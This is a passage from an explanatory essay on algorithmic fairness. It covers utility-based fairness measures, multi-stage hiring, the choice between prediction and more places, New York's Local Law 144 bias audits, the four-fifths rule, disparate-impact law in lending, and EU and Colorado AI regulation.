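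A public register could help if it listed every system in use, the tests each system's owner had run and what the owner did about the results. Britain has a register of government algorithms, but Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that only 11 of the register's records mentioned fraud in February 2026, and that the department responsible for it knows some systems are missing.

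## Can the definitions be widened to cover what they miss?

In a false positive rate, a home visit from an Amsterdam investigator and a one-day delay to a British payment each count as one wrongly flagged person. Many fairness researchers accept such criticisms and respond by building better measures. These capture some of what the older definitions miss, but they require information that courts and agencies often don't have.

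### Counting benefits and harms

Suppose a court wrongly detains 10% of the harmless defendants in each of two groups, so the false positive rates match. But many people in group A would lose their jobs if they missed a few shifts, so a wrongful detention lowers wellbeing by an average of 4 units in group A, compared with 2 in group B. The average loss among harmless defendants is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units in group A, twice the 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units in group B, even though the false positive rates are equal.

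Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, give a general method for making such comparisons. An evaluator first chooses a number, w, for how good or bad each combination of decision and outcome is for the person concerned. This number is called a utility. The evaluator then decides which groups to compare and which people within them have equal claims, and calculates each group's average:

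Average utility = sum over all combinations of [share of people with decision d and outcome y × w(d, y)]

The last choice is a pattern of justice, which is a rule for judging the averages. The older definitions are special cases in which the pattern is always equality:

| Definition | What counts as the benefit or harm | People with equal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The decision | Everyone |
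| Equal opportunity | The decision | Everyone who would turn out well |
| Equal false positive rates | The decision | Everyone without the outcome |
| Predictive parity | The outcome | Everyone who is flagged |

The table makes the moral assumptions behind each definition easier to question. Equal opportunity in lending, for example, assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay it, and that the effect on people who would default doesn't matter. Predictive parity assumes, more strangely, that people have equal claims because they received the same decision, even though that decision is what they might object to.

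*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a similar method to compare two ways of measuring the harm of rejection. Equalising this harm across groups gives demographic parity if every rejection counts, and a version of equal opportunity if only the rejection of people who would have succeeded counts. The choice between these definitions therefore depends partly on whether a bank harms someone by refusing them a loan they would not repay. In the lending model described earlier, the refusal would often protect their credit score.

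Baumann and colleagues also allow patterns other than equality. Suppose the court can choose between four policies, which lead to these average losses:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Policy 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Policy 4 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Equality favours policy 2, although both groups would lose less under policy 4. Maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, favours policy 4. Prioritarianism adds up the losses but gives more weight to the worse-off group, and it favours policy 3 if that group's losses count double. Sufficientarianism requires only that every group reach some minimum, so all four policies pass if the largest acceptable loss is 0.40. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) explains that maximin, prioritarianism and sufficientarianism all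 tolerate some inequality between groups.

Baumann and colleagues' main example is a new drug that cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment is therefore worthwhile for patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so a hospital that treats only those for whom treatment is worthwhile will treat a smaller share of minority patients than of other patients.

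The hospital could satisfy demographic parity by treating more minority patients or by refusing majority patients who would have benefited. Under the first option, a patient with only a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 years instead of 0.4. Neither option helps anyone, and a measure based on utilities would show this.

Such a measure can also capture the benefit of reforms made after the decision. If the court protected detainees' jobs, and this reduced the harm of a wrongful detention in group A from 4 units to 2, the average losses would become equal. The false positive rates would stay at 10% because the court would still detain the same people.

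Comparing averages still can't show whether people in general are treated well. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that a group fairness metric measures only whether departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on some groups than others, not whether the distribution is just. If only 1% of each group reaches a decent minimum, the groups are equal even though nearly everyone has too little. Hertweck and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check separately how far individuals are from what they should receive.

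This second check would partly answer Narayanan's objection to a version of COMPAS with no racial disparities, because a court that jailed far too many people of every race would fail the check. It would not help the man whose file contains someone else's conviction get an explanation or an appeal. Hertweck and colleagues set procedural fairness aside and urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof of fairness.

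### Several decisions in a row

Employers often choose people in stages. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs. A CV screen passes 400 men and 340 women, and interviewers then hire 100 of these men and 72 of these women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women, it is about 0.85 at each stage and 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, for the whole process. With seven such stages, it would be about 0.32.

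In this example there was already a gap at each stage. But a process can be unequal even if every part of it satisfies a definition exactly. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that algorithms that are fair in isolation don't necessarily make a fair system when someone combines them. Imagine that an employer gives every applicant two tests, bought from different vendors:

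| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 400 | 250 |
| Pass only the first | 100 | 250 |
| Pass only the second | 100 | 250 |
| Pass neither | 400 | 250 |

Each test passes 500 men and 500 women, so both vendors can truthfully report perfect demographic parity. If the employer accepts only people who pass both tests, it takes 400 men and 250 women. If it accepts anyone who passes at least one, it takes 600 men and 750 women. The same tests therefore put women at a disadvantage under one rule and men under the other. Neither vendor could have found this out alone, because it depends on how often the same people pass both tests.

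Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that seem unfair on their own can sometimes combine into a fair system. For example, impact ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 at two successive stages multiply to 1. This offers an organisation only limited reassurance, because capable women may be dropping out at the first stage and capable men at the second.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) found that overall gender parity in recruitment hid substantial disparities between stages. It used five years of records from a public employment agency to examine seven stages, including automated processing, the discretion of human analysts and employers' final decisions. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, the overall parity also masked disparities by age, by salary level and for combinations of characteristics.

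To measure a whole process, an auditor has to follow the same people through it, but the records often belong to different organisations. A job site has data on who saw a vacancy, a software vendor on who got a high score, and the employer on who got the job. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes that these organisations use multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Its suggested metrics run from the make-up of the candidate pool to who gets a positive outcome.

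The technique protects privacy, but somebody still has to make the organisations take part. The number of people also shrinks at each stage, so comparisons near the end may be too uncertain to reveal anything but very large gaps.

### What difference would an action make?

Following people through a process shows which decision each person received, but not whether it helped them. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions should treat adopting a predictive tool as a policy change and study its effects.

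They contrast deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The umbrella decision requires only a weather forecast, because an umbrella works whenever it rains and has no effect on the rain. A doctor needs to know what the drug would do for that patient. Risk scores are useful for decisions like the first, but many social programmes involve decisions more like the doctor's.

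Let Y(0) be what would happen to a person without some intervention, Y(1) what would happen with it, and X what the institution knows about them. Then:

Risk = E[Y(0) | X]

Effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

E[ ] means the average for people with the same X. A court that offers help to the defendants with the highest risk is not necessarily offering it to those whom it would help most. Suppose the court has 100 places on a scheme that helps people get to their hearings:

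| | Miss court without help | Miss court with help | Missed hearings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 higher-risk defendants | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 100 lower-risk defendants | 35 | 15 | 20 |

Choosing defendants by risk prevents 5 missed hearings, while choosing them by how much the scheme would help them prevents 20. A calibrated risk score would correctly identify the higher-risk defendants, but it would not measure how little the scheme does for them.

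Liu and colleagues describe a real example from Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used the Public Safety Assessment to recommend defendants for supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring. By their estimates, supervision reduced missed court dates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others with similar risk. A Black defendant and a white defendant could therefore have the same score and receive the same recommendation, but supervision would do less to prevent the Black defendant from missing court. The researchers warn that these estimates aren't enough to decide what the county should do, partly because they don't explain the difference.

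They also describe an American programme that requires unemployed people to attend training if they seem likely to use up their benefits. The economist Dan Black and colleagues found in 2003 that the predicted length of someone's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the programme helped them.

Choosing by effect can be unfair too. If a training course helps only people who already have good qualifications, the most effective policy gives them every place and gives people in greater need nothing. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to help the neediest first. They want agencies to defend that choice openly instead of leaving it implicit in a risk threshold.

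Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks. Nobody observes both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, so researchers have to compare people who received help with similar people who did not. If judges offered the scheme only to defendants who seemed motivated, and the court didn't record this impression, the scheme would look more effective than it was. The comparison also fails if nobody of a certain kind ever received help, or if helping one person affected another's outcome. A randomised trial would avoid the first two problems, but an agency may be unwilling to run one.

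### Better predictions or more places?

An agency with too few places can try to choose people more accurately, or it can create more places. Fairness metrics usually take the number of places as given. Juan Carlos Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the two options using what it calls the prediction-access ratio:

Prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more places / gain from slightly better prediction

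If the ratio is 2, a small increase in places does twice as much good as a small improvement in prediction, so adding places is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much. Perdomo found that expanding access helps far more than improving prediction when places are very scarce and the model already has some predictive power.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. They measure prediction by R², the share of variation in people's outcomes that a model explains. In their mathematical model, better prediction is most valuable relative to expanding access when R² is close to zero or one. Between these extremes, where most real programmes fall, expanding access is usually more valuable, at least until there are enough places for everyone in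 the target group.

They then tested the idea with records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would be out of work, with an R² of only 0.15. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. Offering help to the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, while offering it to 25% would reach 56%. Among 10,000 jobseekers, that expansion would add 1,500 places and reach about 420 more of the long-term unemployed.

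They also tried a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It identified only 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model did, so an agency could use the simple version and make up the difference by helping more people. Caseworkers could also explain it to jobseekers, which would address one of Narayanan's complaints about automated decisions.

This result bears on fairness because two groups competing for scarce places may both gain more from extra places than from a new way of dividing the existing ones. But it applies only if selecting the wrong person does no harm, an assumption Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues state explicitly. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job advice but badly wrong for Amsterdam's fraud investigations, where checking more people would have caught more errors and would also have sent investigators to more innocent applicants.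 The calculation also measures how many people in need a programme finds, not how much it helps them.

### Who decides what an error costs?

All the measures based on benefit and harm require someone to supply the numbers, and the choice of unit alone can reverse a result. Suppose a wrongful detention costs people in group A four weeks' pay and people in group B two weeks' pay. If 10% of harmless defendants in each group are detained, the average losses are 0.4 and 0.2 weeks' pay, so group A is worse off. But if people in group A earn $500 a week and people in group B earn $1,500, a wrongful detention costs $2,000 in group A and $3,000 in group B. Measured in dollars, the average losses are $200 and $300, so group B seems worse off.

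Weeks of pay are probably a better guide to hardship than dollars, since losing a dollar usually matters more to someone with less money. But that is a moral judgement, and a vendor could choose dollars. Group averages also hide differences within each group. A salaried worker in group A may lose nothing, and it would be odd to treat this person's detention as especially harmful because of what happens to others in the group. Where possible, an evaluator should record the circumstances that cause the harm, such as insecure work, and use them directly.

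Small changes in utilities can also change which choice is better. In the cancer example, the patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects was better off without the drug. If the side effects cost 0.5 years of healthy life instead of 0.8, the same patient would expect to lose 0.35 years with treatment and 0.4 without it, and should probably take the drug. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that defining utilities is difficult and offer no general method for doing so.

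One way to estimate utilities is to ask people, as Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson did in their survey about jail and crime. The answers need not be precise if moderate errors would not change the conclusion, as was true of that survey. An evaluator can test whether the preferred policy stays the same across a range of plausible utilities, and report the result.

An agency could also choose how much weight to give each type of error and defend that choice in public. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) start with a model that gives each false negative a weight of α and each false positive a weight of β, then minimizes the weighted total. They limit the gap in false negative rates between any two groups to a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, instead of requiring equal rates. Under that tolerance, rates of 20% and 24% would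 pass.

The tolerance makes a solution easier to find, but as Wu and colleagues admit, it may also let the same disadvantaged group fare worse every time, within the permitted gap. A more basic problem is that their final formula leaves out false positives. A bank that counted only the creditworthy people it refused as errors could get a perfect result by approving everyone.

Their proposals for public accountability are more useful. Officials would choose a definition to suit each problem, explain it in everyday language, say what they had compromised on, and expect criticism. This would give the public something definite to argue about. But officials would still make the choice, and the proposals include no procedure for defendants or benefit claimants to change it.

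*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) suggests shifting the cost of errors to vendors, and in some circumstances to decision makers, by making them legally liable. Liability might also produce better estimates of harm. A court that awarded damages for a wrongful detention would have to put a figure on the harm after hearing from the person detained, and the vendor would have a reason to prevent further wrongful detentions. A vendor that only has to state a utility in a report can choose a low number at no cost.

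### Passing a wider test without helping anyone

A wider measure can still reward bad decisions. Consider a bank that must give two groups the same average change in credit score, counting people it refuses as zero. As in the earlier lending model, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. This bank loses as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan, so it profits from anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying:

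| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Average change per loan | Loans before the rule | Loans after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, safer | 80 | 90% | +52.5 | 80 | 20 |
| Group A, riskier | 20 | 60% | −15 | 20 | 20 |
| Group B | 100 | 70% | +7.5 | 100 | 100 |

Before the rule, scores rise by an average of 39 points per applicant in group A and 7.5 in group B. Everyone in group B already has a loan, so the bank can't raise that group's average and has to lower group A's. Refusing group A's riskier applicants would raise its average, so the bank keeps lending to them and refuses 60 of the safer ones. Both groups now gain 7.5 points per applicant. The bank meets a rule based on real benefits by refusing people whose scores would rise by an average of 52.5 points, while still lending to people whose scores would fall by an average of 15.

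Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that this is a general problem. They find that the decision rules that best combine a decision maker's goals with fairness always set a separate threshold for each group. But sometimes the threshold is an upper limit, so the rule selects the people least likely to succeed, which researchers call cherry-picking. Earlier work had shown that predictive parity can have the same effect. Baumann (2025) reports in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that some constraints meant to improve fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

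A different pattern of justice would avoid the problem in this example. Under maximin, the bank would have no reason to refuse anyone in group A, since refusing them does nothing for group B. But an agency can satisfy any pattern without doing much good. It can satisfy a minimum standard by setting the minimum low, and it can satisfy maximin by considering only a few options, none of them much good for the worst-off group.

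Wider measures may be easier to manipulate than narrow ones, because they involve more choices. An outsider with the right records can recalculate a false positive rate and get the same answer as the vendor. To check an average utility, the outsider also has to judge whether the vendor made reasonable choices about the utilities, who has equal claims, and the pattern of justice. Publishing these choices would at least let critics recalculate the result with their own numbers.

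### Should substantive equality become a formula?

Green opposes putting substantive equality into a formal model. He wants people to use that ideal when they decide which reforms to pursue and whether an algorithm would help. A model of a bail hearing could include the harm of losing a job, but its author would still have to decide whether the problem was the bail hearing, the lack of housing or the criminal law. Liu and colleagues favour formal methods but share some of his concern, warning that a quantitative framework can distort an institution's purposes by promoting some goals and neglecting others.

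Narayanan is more optimistic about quantitative methods. He supports cost-benefit analysis of the whole decision system, which is consistent with his criticism of fairness metrics because such an analysis can show that a court should not use the algorithm. Comparing error rates between groups can't show this without an additional reason.

Green's objection is strongest when an institution treats a model's output as its definition of justice, and weaker when people use the model to compare reforms they have already proposed. Green himself relied on research into whether detention reduces crime, and a campaigner for supported release would want to know how many people it kept out of jail and how many crimes followed. Without such estimates, it would be hard to tell whether a reform meant to narrow inequality does so.

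Narayanan's approach still depends on who draws up the list of options. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to stop scoring every welfare applicant. An otherwise excellent comparison of thresholds, training methods and appeal procedures could still have left that option out.

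## What do legally recognised bias audits establish?

Amsterdam picked its own fairness definition, and Britain's benefits department wrote its own rule for deciding which disparities needed attention. Some laws take part of that choice away from the organisation by telling it what to examine, and one of them dictates the statistic. They differ greatly in what anyone has to show besides a number:

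| Law | Group statistic | What else someone must show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impact ratio by sex and race | Nothing about the ratio's cause or justification | The public |
| US disparate-impact law | Any that reveals a disparity | Whether the practice has a business justification and a less discriminatory alternative | Regulators and courts |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None prescribed | Checks on data, human oversight and, for some users, an assessment of effects on people's rights | Mostly regulators |
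| Colorado, from 2027 | None | Reasons for an adverse decision, with a chance to correct data and ask for human review | The person affected |

### New York's impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion in the city, if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a score meets this condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives a score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply.

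*NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) describes three main duties that employers covered by the law have had since July 2023. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

The audit can be a short calculation. If a tool selects 800 of 2,000 men and 680 of 2,000 women, the selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the impact ratio for women is 34/40, or 0.85. The auditor repeats this for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The ratio is 1 when two groups satisfy demographic parity exactly.

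An employer complies with the law whether it publishes a ratio of 0.85 or 0.30 because, according to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action in response to the results. Nor does the employer have to show that people with high scores do the job better, so the unvalidated hiring tools described earlier can complete the audit process. A low ratio may still help someone who sues under a different law.

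The city's rules also let several employers that use the same tool pool their records for one audit. The 0.85 above could have come from two employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 400 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 400 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,000 | 1.10 |
| Both | 800 of 2,000 | 680 of 2,000 | 0.85 |

Employer 1 could post the combined audit on its website if it had contributed its own records. A woman applying there would then see a figure of 0.85, although the relevant figure was 0.60.

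When a tool gives a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 people and 80 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the rate of men, a ratio of 0.25. Even an accurate ratio for one tool covers only one stage of hiring, and gaps can compound over several stages.

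### The four-fifths rule

Many readers will compare 0.85 with the 0.80 benchmark in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio without adopting the 0.80 benchmark.

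The four-fifths rule helps agencies decide which cases deserve attention. Under the guidelines, a difference too small to violate the rule can still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if it is based on very few people.

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates without accounting for sample size. Suppose an employer selects 40% of men and 34% of women. The ratio is 0.85, which passes whether the employer considered 100 of each or 2,000. If the employer treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly four times in ten with 100 of each, but less than once in 10,000 with 2,000 of each, so chance is a very poor explanation in the larger sample. With only ten of each, selecting four men and three women gives a ratio of 0.75, which fails, though selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

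The result also depends on whether we compare selection rates or rejection rates. If an employer selects 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.84, which passes. But the employer rejected 5% of men and 20% of women, so women were four times as likely to be rejected.

### Who publishes an audit?

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law's definition. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from noncompliance.

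In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It also handled complaints poorly, though applicants who don't know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain.

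The agency accepted most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would help it find missing audits but would not change what the audits contain.

### A disparity that opens an inquiry

American discrimination law treats a number quite differently. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. A disparity is where a disparate-impact case begins. The US housing department, HUD, set out the steps for housing in a 2013 rule, whose history Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) recounts:

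1. The person bringing the case shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
3. The person bringing the case can still win by showing that another practice would serve that purpose with less disparity.

Suppose a mortgage lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The lender answers that the model keeps defaults to 4% of loans. An expert for the applicants then trains a model without one of the inputs. It approves 59% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, with the same 4% default rate. The lender will now find it hard to justify keeping the original. If every alternative had doubled the default rate, the lender could probably have kept its model despite the ratio of 0.70.

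The ratio was 0.70 in both cases, and the outcomes differed because of the search for alternatives. This resembles Fleisher's use of metrics as evidence, except that the law makes somebody responsible for explaining a bad result. The law also gives lenders a reason to look for better models before anyone sues.

The inquiry has limits that Green would recognise. Its second step defines necessity by the lender's purposes, so an accurate model with no good alternative passes even if past discrimination explains why one group defaults more often. At the third step, a court cannot order better schools or higher wages.

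### What lenders did with the law

Lenders have worked under such rules for nearly 50 years. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) give the first empirical account of how lenders test for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. They approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team.

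These teams usually start by sorting models by risk. They check whether any input is a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy for one, and some keep lists of forbidden, doubtful and acceptable inputs. They then review the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for disparate impact. Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely ask borrowers for their race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors into the group statistics in these reviews.

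If the review finds a disparity, many lenders search for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those that lost no more than 1% or 2% in performance. Several interviewees thought removing single inputs no longer worked for complex models, because other inputs can make up for the missing one.

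The hardest question in the process is how much performance a lender should give up for fairness, and regulators never gave a number. Some firms accepted no loss. One vendor had heard modellers reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of predictive power because the original scored 0.50. The vendor pointed out that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't tolerate the same loss for fairness. A lender that ignores a 2% loss when conditions change can hardly call it unacceptable when the purpose is fairness.

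One institution accepted a disparity if the model's predicted default rate for each group matched that group's past rate. The redlining bank described earlier would pass this test because its scores were calibrated by race. A review of the bank's inputs would probably have identified the use of postcodes. Without that review or a search for alternatives, an institution using this test would have accepted the redlining.

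Fear of examiners drove most of this work. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender's fair-lending practices without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for workers to complain. The people interviewed worried more about the financial regulators' examinations than about lawsuits. A lawyer at one firm said that without its legal exposure, "we wouldn't even do this review".

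Examinations also produced a lot of paperwork, including memos in which teams justified disparities. One engineer described firms that wanted "a credible performance" of searching for alternatives. Another firm often did not run statistical tests on ordinary credit models because its lawyers saw little value in testing them. Executives could also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk.

Black and colleagues therefore have good evidence that supervision makes lenders set up teams, run tests and look for alternative models. Their interviews can't show how many more people got loans as a result. They also interviewed no one from a small lender or a state regulator, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work too favourably. A regulator could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing, without naming lenders, how often searches found a better model and how often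 lenders adopted it.

### The federal retreat

The government has since withdrawn much of the pressure that the interviews describe. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

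For credit, the change came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its final rule (CFPB, 2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, reversing a position that regulators had held since the 1970s. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. That step may have mattered more to lenders than the rule, since examinations were their main reason for testing.

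The bureau expects the rule to lower lenders' compliance costs but has no data to estimate by how much. It also acknowledges that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

Courts have not yet decided whether the rule is lawful. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that a second group had sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. But according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims, and the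 Supreme Court may well side with the bureau.

The Fair Housing Act protects mortgage borrowers separately, so the CFPB's rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and other lending outside housing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). State laws also remain in place. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its 2013 rule and leaving courts to work out the steps for housing cases.

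In employment, the four-fifths rule is at risk. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its reading of the law, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The opinion treats hiring procedures as "presumptively job-related", according to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, an account by the law firm Husch Blackwell that also sets out objections from former EEOC leaders. With that presumption, an employer would have much less to prove when challenged over a ratio of 0.60.

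The opinion binds only the EEOC. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that it is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. The statute has expressly provided for disparate-impact claims since 1991, so workers can still sue. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but that the EEOC had not yet issued it.

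The government's main argument is that disparate-impact liability causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. In an August proposal, HUD (2026) reasons that organisations it funds can learn about an unintended disparity only by analysing outcomes by race, and that once they find one, they have an incentive to remove it by treating people differently because of race.

Employers do have this incentive, since they may prefer adjusting their numbers to defending them in court. But the law never required equal numbers, and an employer with a good justification and no better alternative could keep a practice that produced a large disparity. The lending interviews are also evidence against the prediction. Many lenders feared accusations of disparate treatment so much that they kept racial data away from the people who built their models. One let its modellers use an automatic bias check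 but limited the number of runs, in case they worked out applicants' demographics from the results. If anything, these firms were too cautious to use the methods most likely to find a fairer model.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers now have to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. If they stop, they and anyone who later sues them will know less about the employers' tools.

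### Europe and Colorado ask for other things

The EU's AI Act classes many systems that affect access to jobs, credit and public benefits as high-risk and regulates how organisations build and use them, but it sets no fairness metric or passing score. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products).

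Under Article 10, a developer must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which New York's auditors do not have to do. The American hospital score was flawed because it used the cost of care as a measure of illness. Article 10 would require a developer who did this to write the assumption down, where a regulator could question it.

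Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, resisting the tendency to rely on them too much, and overriding them. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made poor use of their power to override, so the existence of that power is weak evidence that a process is fair.

The fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the closest thing in the Act to a review of the whole decision process. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. Banks that score borrowers must do this too, but most private employers need not. Amsterdam's Participation Council could have used such a document to argue that scoring every welfare applicant was disproportionate.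 The Act would not have required the city to agree, and a careless agency could complete every section without learning anything.

Colorado at first took a similar approach. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required users to assess their systems' impact. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops both requirements. It gives people who receive an adverse decision an explanation, a chance to correct wrong information, and a way to ask for human review.

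This would help a loan applicant whose file contains someone else's default, but finding a disparity between groups requires comparing their outcomes. A hundred women could each receive a plausible explanation for a rejection without any of them learning that the tool had rejected women twice as often as men.

### What outsiders can do with a published number

Critics of bias audits worry that a required number becomes the goal. New York's law invites the empty publicity that Narayanan complained of, because an employer can comply with a good ratio and never consider job performance. It may also be able to improve its ratio by pooling its records with those of an employer that has a better one.

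Supporters reply that people need to see how a system performs before they can challenge it. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as valuable because it makes employers account publicly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. The COMPAS dispute supports this reply. ProPublica's counts of defendants let Northpointe, Chouldechova and others recalculate the results and argue over what they meant, which they couldn't have done with only a statement that the tool was fair.

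New York's summaries allow part of that argument. They must give the number of applicants in each group along with the rates, so a reader can check whether chance could explain a gap and whether the gap has grown since the previous year. A rejected applicant might use a low ratio as the first step of a disparate-impact claim. But the summaries don't show who would have done the job well, so nobody can calculate error rates from them, and they don't list the alternatives the employer tried.

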